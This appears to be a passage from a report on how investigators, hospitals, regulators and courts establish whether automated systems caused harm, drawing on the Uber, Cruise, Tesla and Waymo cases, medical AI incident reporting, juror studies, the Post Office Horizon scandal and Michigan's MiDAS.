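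| 6.0 | 44 mph | Had not yet detected her | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected her and labelled her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, a laser sensor, labelled her "other", standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Labelled her a bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
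| 1.5 | 44 mph | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Switched off | Took the steering wheel |

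The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it changed her label it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no history from which to predict her path. It treated her as stationary unless it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, in which case it predicted that she would travel along her lane. It never consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which was the only way it could have predicted that she would cross the road there.

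Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to step in. The software gave the operator no warning when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake hard. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

The delay may not have decided the outcome. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber allowed, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph. But Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph. Removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only slightly unless Uber had also raised this second limit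 or the system had recognised the danger earlier.

The system reported no sensor or system failure. As designed, it held back braking for one second and then did not brake hard. Its labels for Herzberg were wrong, but the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had reason to expect such crossings, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its training taught operators to watch for jaywalkers.

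Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

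### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react.

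Uber had made such inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Managers could review video of the operators but seldom did, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

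The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

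The timeline was more useful for fixing the system than the single probable cause. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to account for jaywalkers, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase (from 5 to 20 m/s³), and left Volvo's system switched on.

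### What the Cruise car misjudged

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted one by the engineering firm Exponent.

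Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) highlights another finding from the same review, that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, and the car was doing 18.4 mph. Under firm braking at 0.9 g, a car needs about 3.8 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves a third of a second for the software and brakes to respond. The software took about half a second to send its first braking command. Few human drivers could have reacted in time, so whether the crash counts as avoidable depends partly on whether the car is compared with a human driver or with what a computer could have done.

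Koopman also examines the seconds before the car's own impact. The car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and nearly five seconds before that impact, its predictions put them on a collision course. But its software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. Soon after the Nissan struck her, the car stopped tracking her consistently, even though the collision had happened in view of the car's camera.

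Exponent explains the dragging more precisely. The software locates a collision by checking where it was tracking objects just before impact. The woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore began a manoeuvre to pull over to the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so it moved off again. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because her body's resistance made the wheels turn at different rates.

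According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct, so both errors were but-for causes. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. As in Tempe, the problem was mainly the limited range of situations the system had been designed to handle, though the map also contained a clear error.

Remote staff in Arizona could not intervene in time, because the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and was already pulling over when they connected. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves.

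### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. Staff planned to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings. At the meeting with NHTSA, the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later.

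NHTSA's order required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and lawyers who knew did not correct the omission. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It added the dragging to the third report only after GM urged it to. By then California had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

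Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California's utilities regulator separately fined the company $112,500.

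The law firm worked for both Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) observes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The report's technical evidence also had gaps. Cruise's incident database recorded who had opened it, but not who had looked at the photographs of the scene. Although Cruise could reconstruct its car's movements to a hundredth of a second, a forensic examination of the presenter's computer couldn't establish which video the company had shown California's officials in their meeting.

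### Recovering the data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

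The plaintiffs wanted the data that would show what Autopilot had detected. The car had sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said it did not have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the deleted data and of its transfer to Tesla. Tesla then found the data on its servers. Its lawyers told the jury the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

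The ordinary crash recorder could have shown McGee's speed and pedal use, but it could not replace this file. Tesla argued that McGee was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that the system should have warned him or braked, and that the name Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. The jury awarded compensation from Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The percentages reflect a judgement about responsibility and do not measure causation. Nobody would have been hurt if McGee had watched the road or if the car had stopped in time,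 so his inattention and the car's failure to stop could each be a but-for cause of the whole harm.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. Business groups also filed a brief supporting Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

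### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. By January 2026, the school district in Austin had counted about two dozen cases in which Waymo's driverless taxis failed to stop properly, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None involved a collision. Waymo said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. To test that claim, an investigator would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped school bus and how often each passed one.

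On 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

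In this case the software stopped the car correctly, but a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Better recognition of buses would have helped only if it had made the question unnecessary or let the car reject the answer. Investigators will need to know what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and how often such answers are wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It has added later cases to the investigation, including one on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

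Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct how they behaved around school buses, and said it had updated them all by November. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus incidents had occurred after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), the early findings are that the car detected the child and braked hard before impact, with no evidence of speeding. Investigators are still examining how well automated driving systems anticipate a child's sudden movements. This matters because a car can react correctly to what it has detected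 and still have missed earlier signs of danger, as the Cruise crash shows.

### Decisions that leave no physical trace

The impact of a crash triggers the vehicle's recorder, gives investigators a time to count backwards from, and leaves damage they can compare with the data. When a city refuses a housing benefit claim because of a wrong score, no event triggers a recording, and the claimant may not object for months. The city would therefore need to record every case. It could then protect a case's records from deletion when there is a complaint, an appeal or a caseworker's override.

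An agency could also adapt the 30-second rule by counting every decision in which a score appeared on the caseworker's screen, whether or not the caseworker claims to have used it. The agency would then not leave out a harmful decision merely because a person took over at the end.

Some parts of the investigation would be easier than in a crash investigation. Volvo had to simulate a pedestrian's movements, but a city that has kept the inputs and the model can rerun a claim exactly. Establishing that the decision was wrong can be harder. It is clear when a car has hit a pedestrian, but a lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

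The school bus cases are the closest match to errors in benefits decisions, because the cars hit nothing and left no damage. They were discovered because the buses had their own cameras and the school district, which was independent of Waymo, reviewed the recordings. A benefits agency could do something similar by having outside caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the system's score.

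## How do hospitals find out whether an AI tool contributed to harm?

A hospital usually learns of a missed diagnosis when the patient comes back, and then someone has to think to ask about the AI tool. Hospitals rarely have an independent record like the footage from the Austin school district's own bus cameras, which the district used to catch Waymo's mistakes.

### A missed bleed

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to a US hospital at night with a headache after a fall. The hospital uses an AI tool that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool doesn't flag his scan, which waits 50 minutes in the ordinary queue. The radiologist reads it as normal and the man goes home. Two days later he returns unable to speak, and a new scan shows a large bleed. A second radiologist finds a thin line of blood at the edge of the brain on the first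 scan.

The second radiologist refers the case to the department's review meeting. The referral form has a question about whether the first radiologist should have seen the blood, but none about software. The reviewers could agree that the blood was easy to miss, give the first radiologist feedback and close the case without anyone asking what the tool had done.

If someone does ask whether the tool contributed, the patient's record may not help, because it doesn't show why a scan wasn't flagged. The tool may have analysed the scan and found nothing, rejected it as unsuitable, or never received it, and the record would look the same in each case. Some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, but an archive that stores only positive findings would have nothing on this scan.

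Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide the path from an AI tool to an injury into five stages. Here is how a reviewer might apply them to this case:

| Stage | Question | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream weakness | Did the scanner produce images of a kind the tool can't handle well? | Image files, instructions for use |
| AI behaviour | Did the tool analyse the scan, and what score did it give? | Logs held by the hospital or the provider |
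| Human response | Did the missing flag reassure the radiologist? | Viewing times, interview |
| Decision | Did the queue or the reading lead to the discharge? | Worklist times, emergency notes |
| Harm | Would treatment on the first night have prevented the damage? | Opinion of brain specialists |

For the second stage, the hospital will probably need the tool's provider to answer several questions:

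- Did the scan reach the tool, and did the tool accept it?
- Which version was running, and with what threshold?
- What score did the scan receive?
- Does the same version miss the blood again when it analyses the same images?
- Have other hospitals reported similar misses?

The version matters because these products change after sale. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received software updates. Only the provider can answer the last question, and the hospital's contract may not require the provider to answer any of the questions.

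The provider might reply that the scan scored 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50, that the tool catches 90% of bleeds as specified, and that nothing malfunctioned. All of this could be true, since one miss doesn't show a malfunction. The radiologist, who read 60 scans that night, may not remember whether the missing flag affected the reading. Many reviews would end there, having found that the tool and the radiologist both missed the bleed, but not whether the tool's miss led to the radiologist's.

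### Reporting to the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the AI software that helps diagnose patients. Some decision-support software is exempt from device law, so the FDA's reporting rules for devices don't cover every AI tool in a hospital.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes when manufacturers must report problems with their devices. A manufacturer must normally report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Poor design,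 bad labelling and user error can also make an event reportable.

Hospitals have a narrower duty to report. They must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The man's hospital would have to report his injury only if somebody there suspected the tool had contributed to it.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues searched it for reports about 823 AI devices and found 943 between 2010 and 2023. Manufacturers and other reporters had classified 857 of these as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose meter with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't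 show either product is unsafe, because their manufacturers may report more diligently.

Many of the reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

A performance problem may affect only one hospital or one group of patients, so a report without a location does little to help detect it. Manufacturers sometimes tried to get the missing information and failed. In one case, the user of a glucose meter "refused to troubleshoot" with the company's staff.

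A report's category can also mislead. Both deaths involved the glucose meter, but the written accounts gave no reason to think it had caused either. In another report, a heart scan analysis by HeartFlow wrongly cleared a patient, who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow classified the event as an injury, then traced the false result to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues consider that classification inaccurate because the software was not the cause, but the rules also cover user error, and the patient was harmed. The category is limited because it describes only what happened to the patient, so a researcher has to read the narrative to learn why.

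Few report narratives identify an error by an algorithm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, and most of its problems were mechanical or electrical. Only 25 of the 266 reports, or 9%, mainly concerned an algorithm's wrong or inaccurate result. Mistakes in using the devices made up 7% of the reports, but 56% of those involved harm, compared with 13% of the reports about problems with the device itself. Even when a report listed the algorithm as the cause, nobody outside the company had necessarily verified it.

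The reporting system was designed for events that happen to one patient at a time. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No report about a single patient would reveal that error. They propose that manufacturers also report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. These reports could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, although a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about.

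### European and British records

European data are harder to search. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not label devices that use AI. The EU's shared database had no working section for safety events, so each country kept its own records. Britain's public register of devices did not disclose product names, and its safety notices were in a separate database with limited search tools. Someone investigating the man's case in London would have struggled to find out whether the same product had missed bleeds elsewhere.

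*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by searching for products by name. The researchers searched for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, using MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, including the UK. Manufacturers issue these notices when they correct a problem with a device. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, the researchers had 179 notices concerning about 40 devices. They found no report or notice for 826 of the 903 devices.

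The absence of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 826 with no report or notice, although the search may have missed some reports or notices because companies use different product names in different countries. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

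Recalls can reveal more about causes than individual reports do. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. That study used a different list of devices and a later cut-off date, so its totals don't match those of Ren and colleagues.

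### ECRI and the public incident databases

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, extended its error-reporting network to AI. Clinicians and hospitals can now use it to report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network could collect cases that the FDA's rules leave out, such as a wrong output that a nurse noticed in time. Reports will still depend on somebody recognising that an AI tool was involved.

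Several public databases collect AI incidents from every field, and Sidhu and colleagues compare how they work:

| Database | What it accepts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Submissions from the public |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harm that occurred | News media |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that cause harm or could do so | Submissions from the public |

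These databases help people find the kinds of failure that have attracted attention, but a missed bleed that a hospital discusses privately is unlikely to appear in any of them.

Sidhu and colleagues also list unsolved problems. AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which other high-risk fields rely on to find hazards early. There is also no agreed way to count a failure that recurs. If a software update made a tool miss bleeds in 300 patients at 50 hospitals, one database could record a single incident and another 300. The AI Incident Database offers several sets of categories, but none has been applied to all its cases, so totals by cause or type of harm are incomplete.

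Automatic monitoring only partly makes up for missing reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. A hospital's monitor can detect that a tool has stopped responding, but not that it has missed a bleed.

### Why report counts are not failure rates

The number of reports about a tool depends on how often hospitals use it, how often it fails, and what people do afterwards:

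reports = N × f × a × r,

where N is the number of uses, f is the failure rate, a is the share of failures that somebody attributes to the tool, and r is the share of those that somebody reports. Here are two invented tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate (f) | 1% | 4% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Share attributed to the tool (a) | 2% | 0.5% |
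| Share of those reported (r) | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 20 | 2 |

Tool A has ten times as many reports, but Tool B fails four times as often. MAUDE doesn't record N, the number of uses, which is needed to calculate any rate. Even if it did, both tools would look equally reliable, with 20 reports per million uses. A regulator would also need to know how many failures people had overlooked.

People are probably more likely to overlook the failures that matter most. If a tool and a radiologist both miss a bleed, nothing draws attention to the tool, and the hospital may record only a human error. The same can happen if the radiologist stopped looking because the tool flagged nothing. Babic and colleagues describe another gap, in which doctors ignore a triage tool they find unhelpful. The doctors have no reason to report a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never learn that the tool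 doesn't work.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. In 2021 a unit of Johnson & Johnson added machine learning to a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the product's roughly three years on the market before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. To learn whether AI made the operations more dangerous, an investigator would need to know how many operations were done before and after the change, and whether surgeons had become more likely to report problems.

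Researchers can measure how often an AI tool errs by checking every case in a chosen set, as they did with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in which a language model had given advice. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 consultations, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk. An error-reporting system would have recorded only some of the harmful cases and would have missed all the cases in which the advice removed a risk.

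A later trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the model. Harmful advice can therefore be fairly common without measurably affecting patients, at least over two weeks and when clinicians check it.

### The American Medical Association's framework

When a hospital can't establish what a tool contributed, the doctor is the easiest person to blame. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework on 29 October 2026 to address this (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives separate responsibilities to doctors, the companies that develop clinical AI, and the organisations that deploy it. The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the tool's development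 and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

In the case of the missed bleed, a division like this could make each party responsible for what it could control: the radiologist for the reading, the provider for the tool's accuracy and stated limits, and the hospital for checking that the tool worked with its scanners. But the hospital would still need the tool's log to find out which of them caused the injury.

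In November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The AMA has an obvious interest in the shield. If a law protected doctors without making anyone else liable, an injured patient could be left with nobody to sue. The disclosure rule would help investigators, because a hospital could compare a suspicious run of misses with the company's own figures.

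### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI result affects jurors' judgements. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to imagine they were jurors in one of two cases, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

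| What participants learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein suggests people tend to think AI gets everything right. Jurors also have good reason to consider the flag, because a warning gives a doctor more cause to look again. How much more cause it gives depends on the tool. If nine in ten of its flags are false alarms, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them, and jurors need that figure to judge the decision fairly.

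The way the radiologist worked also affected whether participants found the radiologist at fault. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a second experiment, in which 282 participants judged another case of a missed brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

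Treatment advice produced a more complicated pattern. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

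| AI advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The German doctors and the US public both rated an unusual dose as more reasonable when AI had recommended it than when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice. The German public made no clear distinction between the two cases. The US public's ratings match the results of an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, reported in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

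These participants all judged short written cases. Real jurors hear competing experts, argue with each other and may have to agree on a verdict, so the percentages don't predict trial outcomes. In the cancer study, the researchers also excluded nearly half of the US participants, mainly for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey.

### What doctors may write down

These findings give doctors mixed reasons to document a disagreement with AI. If a radiologist writes "flag reviewed, bright area is bone", the note is evidence of a careful second look, but it also proves that the warning was on the screen. Leaving the flag out of the report hides both. Bernstein worries that doctors may instead order extra scans to protect themselves. The hospital's records would then contain fewer overrides, and an investigator could mistake this caution for trust in the tool.

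The experiments measured jurors' opinions, so they can't show how often doctors would do any of these things. A hospital can reduce the problem by having its software automatically save both the AI result and the reading the radiologist made before seeing it. Those records would support a radiologist who looked twice, and would show when someone gave up a correct diagnosis after the tool found nothing.

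## How can someone prove in court that the system was wrong?

A patient who sues over a missed diagnosis normally has to prove that a product or someone's conduct fell short of the legal standard, and that this caused the injury. The patient must show that each of these is more likely than not. But the hospital and the AI system's provider hold most of the evidence, such as the logs, test results and code, and a patient who can't get it will lose. The plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla recovered data from the car itself, but someone whose benefits were stopped by a computer has no device to recover data from.

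A court can reduce the imbalance by ordering an organisation to disclose its records, or by presuming a fact until the organisation disproves it. A presumption can also work against the weaker side, as it did in Britain.

### The presumption behind the Horizon convictions

Horizon is an accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the British Post Office, whose branches began using it widely in 1999. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them.

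Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule, and Parliament did so. The Post Office had wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, a presumption that the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up as "the computer is always right" until proven otherwise.

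To rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's records. The presumption also relies on how rarely the system fails, when the court needs to know how likely it is that a system error caused a particular shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches use a system that creates a large false shortfall at 20 of them each year, while theft creates a real one at another 20. The system makes no such error at 99.8% of branches, but it causes half of the large shortfalls. A court that considered only the system's low failure rate would convict many innocent people.

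Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This jump was a good reason to examine the software, although a new system might have detected more real theft.

The presumption applied only in criminal cases. Mayer Brown notes that the equivalent civil rule ended in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. Civil defendants could still lose because they lacked records. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who represented himself, to repay a shortfall of about £26,000. He was also billed £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

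### What the error records showed

Fujitsu's support staff for Horizon kept a record of individual incidents. They also kept a Known Error Log, with thousands of entries describing problems and how to handle them. When about 550 subpostmasters jointly sued the Post Office, it at first resisted disclosing this log. Once the claimants' expert had it, the dispute changed from whether Horizon was reliable in general to which bugs had affected which branches.

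One bug came to light in 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland. A subpostmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 to another branch when the screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu searched for the same pattern and found 112 cases over about five years. Staff had corrected most of them individually without finding the bug.

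In his December 2019 judgment, Mr Justice Fraser compared the two sides' expert analyses with these records. The experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal relied on his findings when it began quashing convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

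The claimants needed money as well as records, and few people could afford a case like theirs on their own. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went to lawyers and the companies that had funded the case. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

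### Reform of the presumption

The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish it. The amendment would have allowed a court to admit computer evidence if it was unchallenged, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) had supported similar requirements. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic research project, had argued for moving the burden of proof to the prosecution because even a software expert may struggle to explain an algorithm.

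The argument against returning to the old rule is that almost every prosecution now involves a computer, and it would be slow to prove that each phone and till worked. The amendment largely met this objection by admitting evidence that nobody challenged. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence than Britain, and that their criminal courts still function.

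The amendment's sponsor withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Arbuthnot thought the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. These rules could require earlier and fuller disclosure, but Arbuthnot observed that the presumption would remain. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge a system without proper access to it. New rules will help defendants only if they make such a challenge possible.

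### How Michigan measured its error rate

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' and treated some discrepancies as fraud. Until August 2015 it could do this without human review. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and treated the case as fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

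The software caused some errors by spreading earnings evenly over time. In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spreading her pay over the whole quarter gives $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in each of the seven weeks she claimed benefits.

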